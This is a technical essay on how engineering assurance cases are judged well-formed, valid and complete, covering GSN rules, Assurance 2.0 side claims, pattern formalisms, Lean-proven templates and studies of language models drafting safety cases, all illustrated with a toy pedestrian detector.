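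*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a higher standard. The subclaims of each step, together with a side claim, should guarantee the parent claim. If they don't, the case's author has to flag the step as inductive and treat it with special care. In the speeding example, the side claim would be that the vehicle is on a public road with a limit below 80 mph. The doubt about private roads remains, but it now applies to the side claim, which needs evidence.

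Part of the disagreement goes back to Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who published an account of argument in the 1950s. SCSC acknowledges that he heavily influenced the early development of GSN, while Rushby calls his influence on the field unfortunate. Toulmin was interested in disputed subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and his account abandons the separation between an argument's form and its subject matter. Rushby wants to keep that separation because it lets people agree on whether a conclusion follows from the premises before they settle whether the premises are true.

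I think Rushby's position is the stronger one, but an author can make almost any step valid by adding a broad enough side claim, such as "nothing else affects safety". A deductive step is useful only if someone examines its side claim as critically as the rest of the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require an argument to be "indefeasibly sound" as well as logically valid. In logic, a sound argument has true premises, but engineers can't be certain that theirs are true. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, points out that full knowledge would require omniscience, so the best people can achieve is well-justified belief. He takes his criterion for sufficient justification from epistemology. A judgement is indefeasible if no credible new information would change it. This is weaker than requiring truth, but still demanding, because the assessor has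 to consider doubts that nobody has raised yet.

### Two meanings of "complete"

"Complete" can mean either finished or missing nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby use "completed" to mean finished. They require the argument to be a connected tree or graph in which every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a residual risk or a reference to another completed argument. The team must also have refuted or accepted every defeater.

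A completed argument can still leave out a hazard. An author is allowed to end a branch with the assumption "these are all the hazards", whether or not it is true. In Assurance 2.0, the soundness requirement and the search for defeaters should catch the omission.

UL addresses omissions with long lists of prompts, which are topics a team has to consider. The lists in the 2020 edition are mainly for cars and vans. The third edition describes the lists as non-exhaustive, and UL expects design teams to add items that matter for their own vehicle and its operating conditions. A team that has answered every prompt has therefore shown that it considered what the committee thought of, which is valuable but does not prove that nothing is missing.

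SCSC says its guidance is meant to help people produce complete assurance cases, but its glossary does not define "complete". It defines "comprehensive" as dealing with "all or nearly all" of something. For a list of hazards, the difference between all and nearly all matters a great deal, because a missing hazard has no branch in the argument and nobody has tested for it.

In a McMaster University thesis supervised by Alan Wassyng, Chowdhury found that earlier research on evaluating assurance cases noticeably lacked defined criteria, and proposed twelve. Five concern structure: syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. Seven concern content: a convincing basis for the case, the rigour of the argument, the quality of the hazard analysis, the argument for completeness, the handling of repeated arguments, whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and confidence.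 Each criterion has one version for the developer and another for an external reviewer.

Chowdhury treats the argument that a hazard analysis is complete as a separate criterion from the quality of the analysis. This is useful because a team can do a careful hazard analysis without giving readers any reason to think it found every hazard. The terms are not standardised here either. Chowdhury lists robustness under structure, while SCSC leaves it to the criticism step, after the structural checks.

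| | Well-formed | Valid | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSC, GSN review | No circular support, unsupported claims, unexplained evidence or loose fragments | Not a separate test; premises must be strong enough for the conclusion | Split between unsupported claims and coverage |
| SCSC, guidance | No definition among its terms for arguments | The premises cannot all be true and the conclusion false | Defines "comprehensive" instead: all or nearly all |
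| Bloomfield and Rushby | Connected tree or graph, as part of "completed" | Subclaims and side claim guarantee the parent claim | Every branch ends in a permitted way; no open defeaters |
| UL 4600 | "Acceptably well-formed" | Every claim has evidence, and the evidence is factual | "Acceptably complete", with the help of prompt lists |
| Chowdhury (nearest criterion) | Syntax | Rigour of the argument | Argument for completeness |

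### Judging a pattern, a step or a finished case

Some of the confusion comes from applying the same word to both patterns and finished arguments. A reviewer can check that a pattern follows the rules of the notation, which allow placeholders and undeveloped goals that would be faults in a finished argument. But a pattern can't be sound, because a claim such as "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}" isn't true or false until someone fills in the blanks.

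Validity applies most naturally to a single step. A reviewer can sometimes check a step while it is still in a pattern by asking whether its subclaims would guarantee the parent claim however an author filled in the blanks. The step over hazards in SCSC's software pattern needs more than a complete list of hazards to pass this test. The software's contribution to each hazard could be acceptable while the combined contribution is too much, so the step also needs a side claim about the total risk.

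For whole patterns, where the conditions for validity are harder to state, Bloomfield and Rushby propose what they call theories. A theory is a self-contained description of an assurance method or subsystem, with its own argument and parameters to fill in. Ideally, someone would certify each theory in advance, and authors would then use it in their cases much as programmers call a subroutine. Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories in place of guidelines. Certification would save reviewers from checking the same reasoning for every new system, but they would still have to check whether the system meets the theory's conditions.

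Soundness and completeness belong to the finished case, because they depend on the facts of one system. A case can fail even when its pattern doesn't, as SCSC's own example shows. SCSC supplies a table of data for filling in the blanks in its software pattern. For an aircraft's brake control software, the table lists three hazards: running off the side of the runway, overrunning it, and fire from overheated brakes. Every entry in the column for how the software might contribute to each hazard is "TBD". SCSC says this is acceptable during development but not in a published argument. It also warns that a blank line in such a table may mean either that the pattern needs nothing there or that the author forgot to fill it in.

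Likewise, in the AMLAS stop-sign example, an author can follow the patterns exactly and still rely on a doubtful step, such as the single score, or doubtful data, such as the synthetic rain.

### Why the order matters

SCSC lists its review steps in order of necessity as well as difficulty, and sees little point in continuing after a failed step. One reason is that review can take a long time. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. An expert could waste a week on the evidence for a claim that has no connection to the rest of the argument. Another reason is that an unclear argument is easily mistaken for a weak one. A reviewer who disputes the 99.5% figure before learning what the team counts as finding a pedestrian may be disputing a claim the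 team didn't make.

The tests also need more judgement as the review goes on. A program can find a circular argument without knowing what the sentences mean. To judge whether a step is valid, someone has to understand the sentences and try to imagine a case where the subclaims are true and the parent claim is false, such as a night drive in the example above. To judge whether a list of hazards is complete, someone has to know about the streets, the car and how similar systems have failed, and there is no obvious point to stop looking.

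The order is not strict, though. Checking that every branch ends somewhere is a mechanical part of completeness and can be done at the start. A newly discovered hazard adds a branch to the argument, so the reviewer has to check the structure and reasoning again. This is one reason SCSC recommends reviews throughout a project. Another is that a flaw in the strategy is much easier to fix early.

The order also affects who does the work. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the independent assessor mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, and can be from the same company. The substantive technical assessment is a self-assessment that uses experts from the development team. The most difficult judgements therefore fall to people who have a stake in the answer. SCSC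 is more optimistic about self-review, and says the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe. It still wants reviewers to be somewhat independent of the writing of the case, or at least able to imagine what they would find unconvincing if they had to approve it.

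## How is a pattern or argument checked for being well-formed?

Checking whether an argument is well-formed mostly means comparing its diagram with the rules of GSN. Under SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), only goals, strategies and solutions may support a goal, and only goals may support a strategy. Contexts, assumptions and justifications may attach only to goals and strategies. A goal may not support itself, either directly or through a chain of other goals.

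Loops are easy to create by accident. Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector claims that it works in rain because it passed a test on synthetic rain images. The team argues that the images are realistic because the detector behaves the same way on them as in real rain, and supports this with the original claim that the detector works in rain. A program will find the loop if the last link leads back to the original box. But the author might instead draw a new box that reads "The detector performs adequately in wet weather" and cite the synthetic test beneath it. The reasoning is still circular, but the program finds no loop because the two claims are separate elements.

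*Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2015), a NASA report, turns the rules into mathematical conditions. It treats an argument as a set of labelled nodes joined into one or more trees, and requires the top node of every tree to be a goal. This rules out orphaned evidence, because a test report that isn't linked to a goal is a single-node tree whose top node is not a goal. A stray goal would meet this condition, but it would break the rule that a full argument may have only one top node.

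A claim with no support beneath it is a fault unless its author has marked it as undeveloped. The open-source GSN tool documented in *Syntax in YAML* warns when a goal or strategy has neither support nor this mark. The pedestrian tree passes this check because its author marked the false-braking goal as undeveloped.

The definitions differ in how strict they are:

| Question | SCSC's standard | Denney and Pai's strict definition |
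|---|---|---|
| May a goal rest directly on another goal? | Yes | No, there must be a strategy between them |
| May two goals share the same evidence? | Yes | No |
| May a strategy rest directly on evidence? | No | No |
| May links form a loop? | No | No |
| What may be undeveloped? | Goals and strategies | Goals and strategies |

The pedestrian tree is well-formed by SCSC's standard but doesn't meet the strict definition, because the missed-pedestrian goal is supported directly by the goal about finding 99.5% of pedestrians. To fix this, the author would have to add a strategy that explains why that detection rate is enough, which would be useful because this is the most doubtful step in the tree. Denney and Pai acknowledge that engineers often break both of the stricter rules, and their software also supports a relaxed definition.

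*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the whole GSN standard into a form that software can reason over, including 58 logical rules. If an engineer records that an assumption has failed, the software also marks every element stated in the context of that assumption as failed. It doesn't do the reverse, because one good assumption doesn't make a claim true. Users can also search for goals without evidence, or for solutions that point to no actual document. But the software does not check the sentences inside the boxes, so a goal that read "Rain" would pass, although SCSC requires a full statement. A person, or a language model of the kind that Yu and colleagues studied as reviewers, would have to catch that error.

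### Patterns as labelled graphs

Denney and Pai wanted to know what a pattern must look like for every argument built from it to be well-formed. They define a pattern as

P = ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩

where N is the set of nodes, l and p hold the labels on nodes, and the arrow stands for the links. A choice among three strategies is a single link with three ends. The functions m and c give the ranges, written L..H, for repetitions and choices respectively. An optional branch has the range 0..1, and a "2 of 3" choice has the range 2..2.

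The ranges remove an ambiguity in the drawings. Denney and Pai read a solid ball as "zero or more", but in SCSC's 2021 standard an unlabelled ball means "one or more". Under the older reading, an author could fill in an "argument over each hazard" with no hazards.

Patterns, unlike finished arguments, may contain loops, because some arguments repeat at every level of a system. Denney and Pai's requirements pattern starts from the claim that a requirement holds. Someone using the pattern can break the requirement into lower-level ones, derive requirements allocated to particular parts of the system, or appeal to a verification method such as testing. The first two options produce new claims of the same kind, so the pattern loops back to the same choice, and only the third ends in evidence.

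Without that third option, the author could never finish. Denney and Pai exclude such patterns by requiring a pattern to be well-founded. They write a →must B when every sufficiently long loop-free path from node a passes through some node in the set B. A pattern is well-founded if, whenever a →must B and a is not in B, at least one node b in B lacks b →must a, so that some path leads out of the loop. The definition uses a set of nodes because checking them one at a time would miss the problem. If only the two kinds of breakdown were available, the author would not have to use either one in particular, but both would lead back to the start.

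The other two conditions concern parents and repetition. A node may have several parents in a pattern only if they are alternatives, so that it has only one parent in the finished argument. A repeated branch must have a placeholder at its start or further down, before any other repetition of fixed text. Otherwise the author would get several copies of the same text with no facts to tell them apart.

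Denney and Pai define a pattern's meaning as the set of all arguments that an author can produce from it by filling placeholders, resolving choices, copying repeated branches and unrolling loops. The order of these steps matters, because an author who picks a verification method before unrolling a loop must use that method at every level of the argument, whereas unrolling the loop first lets her pick a different method at each level.

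### Filling in a pattern from a table

Denney and Pai built this theory into AdvoCATE, an assurance-case tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. AdvoCATE can ask the user for each value in turn, or it can fill in a whole pattern from a table. The following toy pattern makes a claim about training data, a much simplified relative of the data pattern in AMLAS:

- G1: "{Data set} is sufficient for developing the pedestrian detector"
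- S1: "Argument over each required property"
- G2: "The data set meets its requirement for {property}", repeated one or more times
- S2: "Argument over each check of the property"
- G3: "The {check} gave a satisfactory result", repeated one or more times
- E1: "{Report}"

Each node rests on the one listed below it. The table has a column for every node with a placeholder, and S1 and S2 have no columns because their text is fixed:

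| Join point | G1 | G2 | G3 | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) | Street images, version 3 | [relevance, completeness] | (camera comparison, [rain count, child count]) | (R1, [R2, R3]) |
| G2, completeness | | | wheelchair count | R4 |

The brackets show which values belong together. The camera comparison checks relevance, and the counts of images with rain and of images with children check completeness.

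The algorithm goes through the table row by row, reading each row from left to right. The first row's join point is blank, so that row starts at the top of the pattern. The algorithm creates G1 with the name of the data set, adds S1, and attaches two copies of G2 beneath it, one for relevance and one for completeness. It adds a copy of S2 under each property, then attaches one check to the relevance branch and two to the completeness branch, using the position of each value in the brackets to find its parent. Finally, it attaches a report to each check. The pattern's six nodes have now become twelve. The algorithm then uses the second row's join point to add the later count of wheelchair users under completeness.

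Denney and Pai require that the number of values in a table lie within the pattern's ranges, and that no value appear without a value for the node above it. They sketch a proof that the algorithm always produces a well-formed argument, or the upper part of one, if the table meets these requirements and the pattern meets the three conditions on loops, parents and repetition. If the table also has values all the way down every branch, the argument is a full instance of the pattern. In 2015 they had not yet written automatic checks for the conditions on loops and repetition, so the guarantee depended on the pattern's author checking those conditions by hand.

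The toy table meets every requirement, but it leaves out accuracy and balance, two of the four data properties in AMLAS. The pattern requires at least one property, so the resulting argument is still a full instance. The diagram doesn't show the omission either, because the algorithm creates nodes only for values in the table. Denney and Pai mention keeping unfilled nodes in the diagram, with their placeholder marks, as an alternative. That would help when a table has no entry for a particular node, but not here, because the pattern doesn't specify how many properties to expect. A range of 4..4 would make the table fail, but any four entries would satisfy it. AMLAS has a separate goal for each property, which is safer.

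Denney and Pai expect reviewers to save effort by examining one small pattern instead of many large arguments. This seems plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Graydon's 2015 survey of twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments found that most only speculated about the benefits, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024).

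### Language models that fill in patterns

Someone has to fill in Denney and Pai's table before the algorithm can run. Odu and colleagues tried to avoid this step by giving a language model the pattern and a description of the system. They wrote each pattern as a list of statements called predicates. For example, "SupportedBy (S0, [G1, G2], 2)" means that goals G1 and G2 support strategy S0 at the second level of the tree, and "HasPlaceholder (G1)" means that G1 has a blank to fill.

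Odu and colleagues took published patterns and finished cases for five systems: the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the underwater vehicle BlueROV2, an infusion pump, an instant-messaging server and DeepMind's system for diagnosing retinal disease. Some prompts included the DeepMind case as a worked example, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) had to write the other four. The nine experiments, each run five times, varied whether the prompt included the example, the predicates, information about the system and an explanation of GSN.

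Each output was scored against the published case in three ways, with 1 as a perfect match. Exact match compares characters, BLEU compares short sequences of words, and semantic similarity is meant to compare meaning. Without a pattern or any other help, no median score was above 0.23. Many of these outputs were also not well-formed. Some had no identifiers, one used the letter S for both strategies and solutions, and another included an element called "Inference", which GSN doesn't have.

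The models did much better with patterns, but unevenly:

| System | Best median exact match | Best median semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Infusion pump | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Messaging server | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Information about the system mattered most. For the infusion pump, GPT-4o's median similarity was 0.81 with all four kinds of help but 0.37 without the information about the pump. For ACAS Xu, information about the system made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which reached an exact match of 0.82 from the predicates alone and 0.79 with all the help. A likely reason is that much of the published ACAS Xu case repeats the pattern's fixed text, so a model can score well by copying it. Odu and colleagues wrote part of that reference case by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu", so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can build an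 argument.

The clearest errors came from repeated branches. The published BlueROV2 case has 24 elements, whereas GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo produced 18. The pattern's labels allowed "one or more" or "zero or more" branches, which gave the models no exact number to follow. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one hazard branch where the published case has three. GPT-4o wrote three, but it also filled in two that the published case leaves undeveloped. All of these counts fit the pattern's ranges, so a structural check would not show which was right. In AdvoCATE the number of branches comes from the table, so whoever writes the table has to decide it.

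Two of the researchers, both experienced in system assurance, also rated the forty cases from the most successful experiment on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, both roughly "moderately reasonable". Odu and colleagues conclude that such models can write first drafts for people to correct. Both models are now far behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

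None of the scores measures whether an argument is well-formed, since a correct argument with different wording gets a low score and a close copy with one misplaced link gets a high one. The models sometimes repeated a goal under the same identifier or left pattern symbols in a finished case, and a simple program could catch both mistakes. A sensible arrangement is for the model to write a draft and a program to check its structure, so that the human reviewer can concentrate on the content.

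### What a flawless diagram can hide

In a master's thesis, Odu (2024) used AMLAS to write a safety case by hand for the component of the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo that predicts where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. Two reviewers rated the draft on nine criteria, including well-formedness, from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low), and the average rating was 1.28.

The content was much weaker than the rating suggests. Odu applied only the AMLAS stages for scoping, safety requirements and deployment, leaving out those for data, learning and verification. He assumed that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour, and he had no access to live driving or simulation data for studying the effects of changes. One requirement limits the average error in predicted positions to 0.001 metres, a precision nobody can achieve for a pedestrian's path. The review criteria were mostly about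 structure and wording, so a case could score well on them without good evidence.

A language model then wrote the same case with full help, and the median semantic similarity between its output and Odu's version was 0.81. A model scores higher on this measure if it reproduces the unrealistic requirement.

A diagram can also be flawless even though the test data behind it has leaked. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an undermining defeater, that half of the pedestrian detector's test images come from the same drives as the training images, and that each half shows the same number of pedestrians. The detector finds all the pedestrians in the familiar half, partly because it trained on the same people in the same streets, and 99% of those in the new half. The reported overall figure of 99.5% is correct, so the goal appears to be met. On new streets, however, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians,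 twice as many as the requirement allows.

If all the test images had leaked, the report would contain no evidence about new streets. The diagram would show the same goal, arrow and solution however many images had leaked. AMLAS includes a claim that verification was independent of development, which at least prompts the author to think about leaks, but the author can support that claim with a document that is wrong. Even a search for duplicate files might find nothing, because two frames taken a second apart are different files, so someone has to check which drive each image came from.

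Evidence can also be about the wrong version of the model. Suppose the team tests the detector in March and retrains it in May with more images of cyclists. The retrained network may do worse on pedestrians, even if its code and structure are the same. If nobody repeats the test, the March report stays beneath the goal and the argument remains well-formed.

Software can help more with this problem than with leaked data, provided that the team records the right facts. One search from Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues finds evidence added more than 180 days ago, but age is a poor guide. Retraining can make a report out of date the day after the test, and a year-old report may still be good evidence if the network hasn't changed. It would be better to store a digital fingerprint of the network's weights in both the test report and the safety case, and have a program compare them.

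*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) links the argument even more closely to the system. The tool generates an assurance case from a model of the system's architecture, so a design change can make a claim fail. In one example, a drone's motor controller should receive only messages that have passed through a decryption component. When the design included a safety controller that could bypass decryption, the tool marked the claim as failed, although the claims and rules had not changed. The tool could detect the bypass because it appears in the architecture model. Retraining a network changes none of its connections to other components, so the tool would detect retraining only if the team also recorded the network's version in the model and wrote a rule that compared it with the version in the test report.

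## When is a step in the argument valid?

A step is valid if its subclaims guarantee the parent claim. Engineers usually call such a step deductive. In an inductive step, the subclaims only make the parent claim likely. An argument can obey every rule of its notation and still contain an invalid step.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, describes an inductive step that he finds in most safety arguments. The premises are that the team identified hazards adequately and has acceptably managed every hazard it identified. The conclusion is that the team has acceptably managed all hazards. An accident caused by a hazard nobody thought of would refute the conclusion even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "the team has identified all hazards" would make the step deductive. Graydon objects that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", since someone still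 has to infer from the quality of the hazard analysis that the list is complete. Much of the dispute about validity is over whether it is worthwhile to relocate the induction.

Rushby suggests that reviewers search for counterexamples to a step systematically, as engineers search a design for hazards. One of his examples comes from DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software. The parent claim is that the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements, and one subclaim is that the software requirements comply with the system requirements. They could comply and still include an extra behaviour that is absent from the system requirements. The step therefore needs a second subclaim, that every software requirement traces back to a system requirement. Even that may be too weak, because if engineers trace only the conditions stated explicitly in the software requirements, an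 "else" clause covering all remaining cases could still introduce the extra behaviour.

### The Assurance 2.0 rule

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want argument steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They argue that if the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, then either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. They accept inductive steps early in a project. An author can then attach a side claim that reads "something missing here". This makes the step deductive on paper, and the side claim stays in the diagram, without evidence, as a reminder of the gap.

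Authors must also build their arguments from five kinds of step, called building blocks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, recommends such blocks for self-driving vehicles too, to separate deductive from inductive reasoning. The examples below are for a toy pedestrian detector.

| Building block | What the author does | Example | Possible side claim |
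|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Finds pedestrians reliably" becomes "misses at most 5% of pedestrians within 40 metres" | A detector that meets this figure is reliable enough for the brake |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The miss rate in use rests on the miss rate in a test | The test data represent real use |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim for day and one for night | The parts cover all operating conditions |
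| Calculation | Derives one value from others | The overall miss rate comes from the rate in each condition | The formula and the share of each condition are correct |
| Evidence incorporation | Draws a claim from a document | The test report supports "the detector missed 90 of 3,000 pedestrians" | The labels on the test images are correct |

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby add a sixth block, the exact defeater, which introduces the negation of a claim so that the team can argue for or against it.

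A side claim is logically another subclaim. "If the side claim is true, the subclaims guarantee the parent" is equivalent to "the side claim and the subclaims together guarantee the parent". Bloomfield and Rushby keep the two apart because the conditions under which a step works are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers can examine them more easily if they are stated separately. In a step over hazards, for example, the side claim covers both the completeness of the list and the combined risk. The author can support a side claim with its own argument or leave it as an explicit assumption, and a reviewer can attach a defeater to it.

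GSN authors put such conditions in various places. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) includes a GSN example with the assumption "All hazards have been identified" and the justification "SIL apportionment is correct and complete". (A SIL, or safety integrity level, grades how dependable a safety function must be.) The argument needs both statements, and either could be false. But a justification in GSN is supposed only to explain the author's choice, so a reviewer may not think to ask for evidence that the apportionment is correct.

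Bloomfield and Rushby use "valid" differently when they assess a whole argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they count each step as a premise of the form "if these subclaims are true, so is the parent". The argument is then valid if its diagram is connected, has a single top claim and ends in evidence or assumptions. Software can check all three conditions. A person has to judge whether the subclaims guarantee the parent, which is a question of soundness. Their tool, Clarissa/ASCE, doesn't interpret the sentences in the boxes, and it treats every step as good until a user attaches a defeater. An argument can therefore pass the tool's validity check and still contain a step that doesn't follow.

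### Splitting a claim over parts

Torin Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto worked out the exact condition for one common kind of decomposition. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, call it the domain decomposition template. The parent claim is that every member x of a set S has a property P:

for all x in S, P(x)

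The author chooses parts X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ and writes one subclaim for each part, that all its members have the property. The step is valid if the parts cover S:

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

Every member of S must belong to at least one part. The parts may overlap, and they may contain things outside S, which only creates extra work. If the subclaims are true, every member of S has the property, because each member belongs to some part and has the property by the subclaim for that part.

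An earlier paper, *PLACIDUS* (2024), by Murphy, Viger and colleagues, prints the condition the wrong way round, as X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ ⊆ S. Under that version, a team could make "dry days" the only part in its split of all driving conditions, test the detector only on dry days, and conclude that it works on wet nights.

The Toronto group proves its templates in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. For *PLACIDUS*, Murphy and colleagues first defined a small version of GSN in Lean's formal language. A goal holds a proposition, and the evidence for a goal is a proof of that proposition. They call an argument deductive if, at every strategy, the subgoals together imply the parent goal.

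They then defined a template as a function that takes a claim and some extra data, such as a list of parts, and returns a list of subarguments. A template is valid if every argument it can produce is sound. Many templates are valid only under a condition. For domain decomposition, the parts must cover the set. Lean can't prove the misprinted version because it is false, but Lean checks only formal text, not a paper's prose.

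The group had proved a similar theorem by January 2021, along with one for a second template, property decomposition, which splits the property instead of the set. This template needs no covering condition, but the smaller properties must together imply the larger one. *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases* (Murphy, Chechik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vending machine. If payment always comes before serving, and serving always comes before a restart, then payment always comes before a restart. The paper's tool lets an engineer pick from a catalogue of about 30 common statements about the order of events, and searches for a Lean proof that the split is deductive.

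An argument can still be invalid if its author fills in a proven template wrongly. Viger, Murphy and colleagues report in *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* that filling in proven templates remains error-prone, so they also had Lean check the finished arguments in two case studies. This works well when S is a set of states in a software model, because the computer has the full definition of S. Nobody has such a definition of the streets on which a car will drive, so engineers have to judge whether a list of driving conditions leaves anything out.

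### A missing condition

A toy example shows how a gap in test coverage affects the miss rate. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most 5% of the pedestrians it encounters, and its team has tested it in three of four conditions. Each condition's share of use is its share of all pedestrians encountered.

| Condition | Share of use | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
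| Day, dry | 50% | 3% | 1.5 points |
| Day, wet | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| Night, dry | 20% | 6% | 1.2 points |
| Night, wet | 10% | Untested | 0 to 10 points |

The three tested conditions contribute 3.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. On wet nights, the detector might miss nobody or everybody, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 3.5% and 13.5%. The claim "at most 5% overall" therefore doesn't follow from the test results. A careless author could hide the gap by leaving out the last row and dividing 3.5 by 0.9, which gives 3.9%. That is the correct rate for the tested conditions, but it equals the overall rate only if the detector does as well on wet nights as it does on average in those conditions.

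The side claim "the miss rate on wet nights is at most 15%" would make the step valid, because the last row could then add at most 1.5 points. It also gives the team a specific figure to check. Nobody has tested the detector on wet nights, and wet roads reflect headlights, so the miss rate could exceed 15% even though it is only 6% on dry nights.

Suppose the team now runs the test and finds a miss rate of 12%. The overall rate is 3.5 + 1.2 = 4.7%, so the detector meets the 5% limit overall. But the claim "at most 5% in every condition" is false, and it was false before the new test, because the detector misses 6% of pedestrians on dry nights. The two claims are easy to confuse in a safety case. If the rate is at most 5% in every condition, it is also at most 5% overall, because an average can't exceed the largest of its values, but the reverse doesn't hold. Here the overall rate is 4.7%,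 yet the detector is four times as likely to miss a pedestrian on a wet night as on a dry day.

Each claim also needs its own side claim. "At most 5% in every condition" fits the Toronto template, and its side claim is that the four conditions cover every case. Even then, it applies only to those four conditions, not to narrower ones within them. The 3% for dry days is an average, which could include a much higher rate when the sun is low. The side claim for "at most 5% overall" is that the list is complete and the shares are right. If the shares in winter were 30%, 15%, 30% and 25%, in the order of the table, the same detector with the same four miss rates would miss 6.3% of pedestrians.

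### From test data to real use

The miss rates in the table are supposed to be true of real streets, but the team measured them on test images. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to separate these two claims. The evidence incorporation step supports a claim about what the team measured, such as "the detector missed 90 of 3,000 pedestrians in the dry-day test". A substitution step then infers the useful claim, that the detector misses about 3% of pedestrians on dry days in use. On its own, the substitution step is inductive, because the detector could do well on the test images and badly on the road.

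The obvious side claim is that the test data are representative of dry-day use, but whether this makes the step valid depends on what "representative" means. If it means that the detector has the same miss rate in use as in the test, the step is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the side claim, which is as hard to support as the conclusion. If it means that the test pedestrians are a random sample of those the car will meet, the side claim is easier to investigate, but the conclusion that follows is statistical. For 90 misses among 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians, a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.5% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. The claim should then be about that limit. The calculation requires independence, so it would not apply to 3,000 images of 300 people.

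Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this kind of gap with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put extra armour on its aircraft, and had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour more. But the sample left out planes that had crashed. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with badly damaged engines had probably not returned, and advised putting armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. The measurements were accurate, and the mistake would have come in the step from damage on the surviving planes to the survival of all planes.

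Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto works through a similar step for random testing, which some nuclear cases use to support a claim about how often a system will fail when needed. The first draft of the argument derives the reliability figure directly from the test report. The second separates the fact "the system passed N tests" from the inference about reliability, and adds a side claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. This exposes a flaw in how the fact is stated, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. The analyst changes the fact to say that the system handled N successive demands without a failure, and that there were no other failures.

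Further doubts then arise about whether the test procedure was sound, whether the method of judging the results was sound, and whether the team tested the software that will actually run. All three apply to the pedestrian detector, where the team judges results against human labels and may retrain the network after the test.

Teams that use mathematical proof face the same problem. One argument in *PLACIDUS* uses a program that checks every possible behaviour of a model of a system to show that the system meets a requirement. The example leaves only one of the argument's four subgoals undeveloped, the claim that the model faithfully represents the system.

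No test set represents real streets perfectly, so a strict reader could reject the side claim as false. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) address this with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the decision at hand. They want the safety case to identify its simplifications and argue that each is true enough. For the detector, the safety case's author might acknowledge that the test images contain fewer cyclists than the streets do, and argue that the difference couldn't push the miss rate past the limit. This takes more work than writing "the data are representative", but it gives a reviewer something specific to dispute.

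### Is it better to move the doubt?

Adding a side claim doesn't remove any doubt about the detector, but Rushby argues for it because nobody can measure the doubt in an inductive step. If the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, some missing premise must be needed to complete the step, and if nobody can imagine one, the step is a fallacy. An author who knows something about the missing premise should add it to the argument, and one who knows nothing about it can't estimate how much it matters. In the miss-rate example, the missing premise was easy to find, and stating it turned a vague worry about wet nights into a limit of 15%.

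He also argues that deductive steps make a large case easier to review, because reviewers can check them one at a time. For an inductive step, they have to decide whether its gap is insignificant or whether another part of the case deals with it. Authors uneasy about a gap also tend to add extra claims "just in case", with no way to tell when they have enough.

A philosophical objection to this position comes from the study of scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature unless something rigid encases it, someone is hammering one end flat, or one of endless other exceptions applies. If no list of conditions is complete, then every step about the real world is inductive. Rushby replies that calling every step inductive is philosophically pure but has no practical benefit. Someone who writes a deductive step commits to having found all the conditions that matter.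 Rushby says of this commitment, "this is where we make our stand". He concedes that it is philosophical hubris, but thinks it provokes better reviews.

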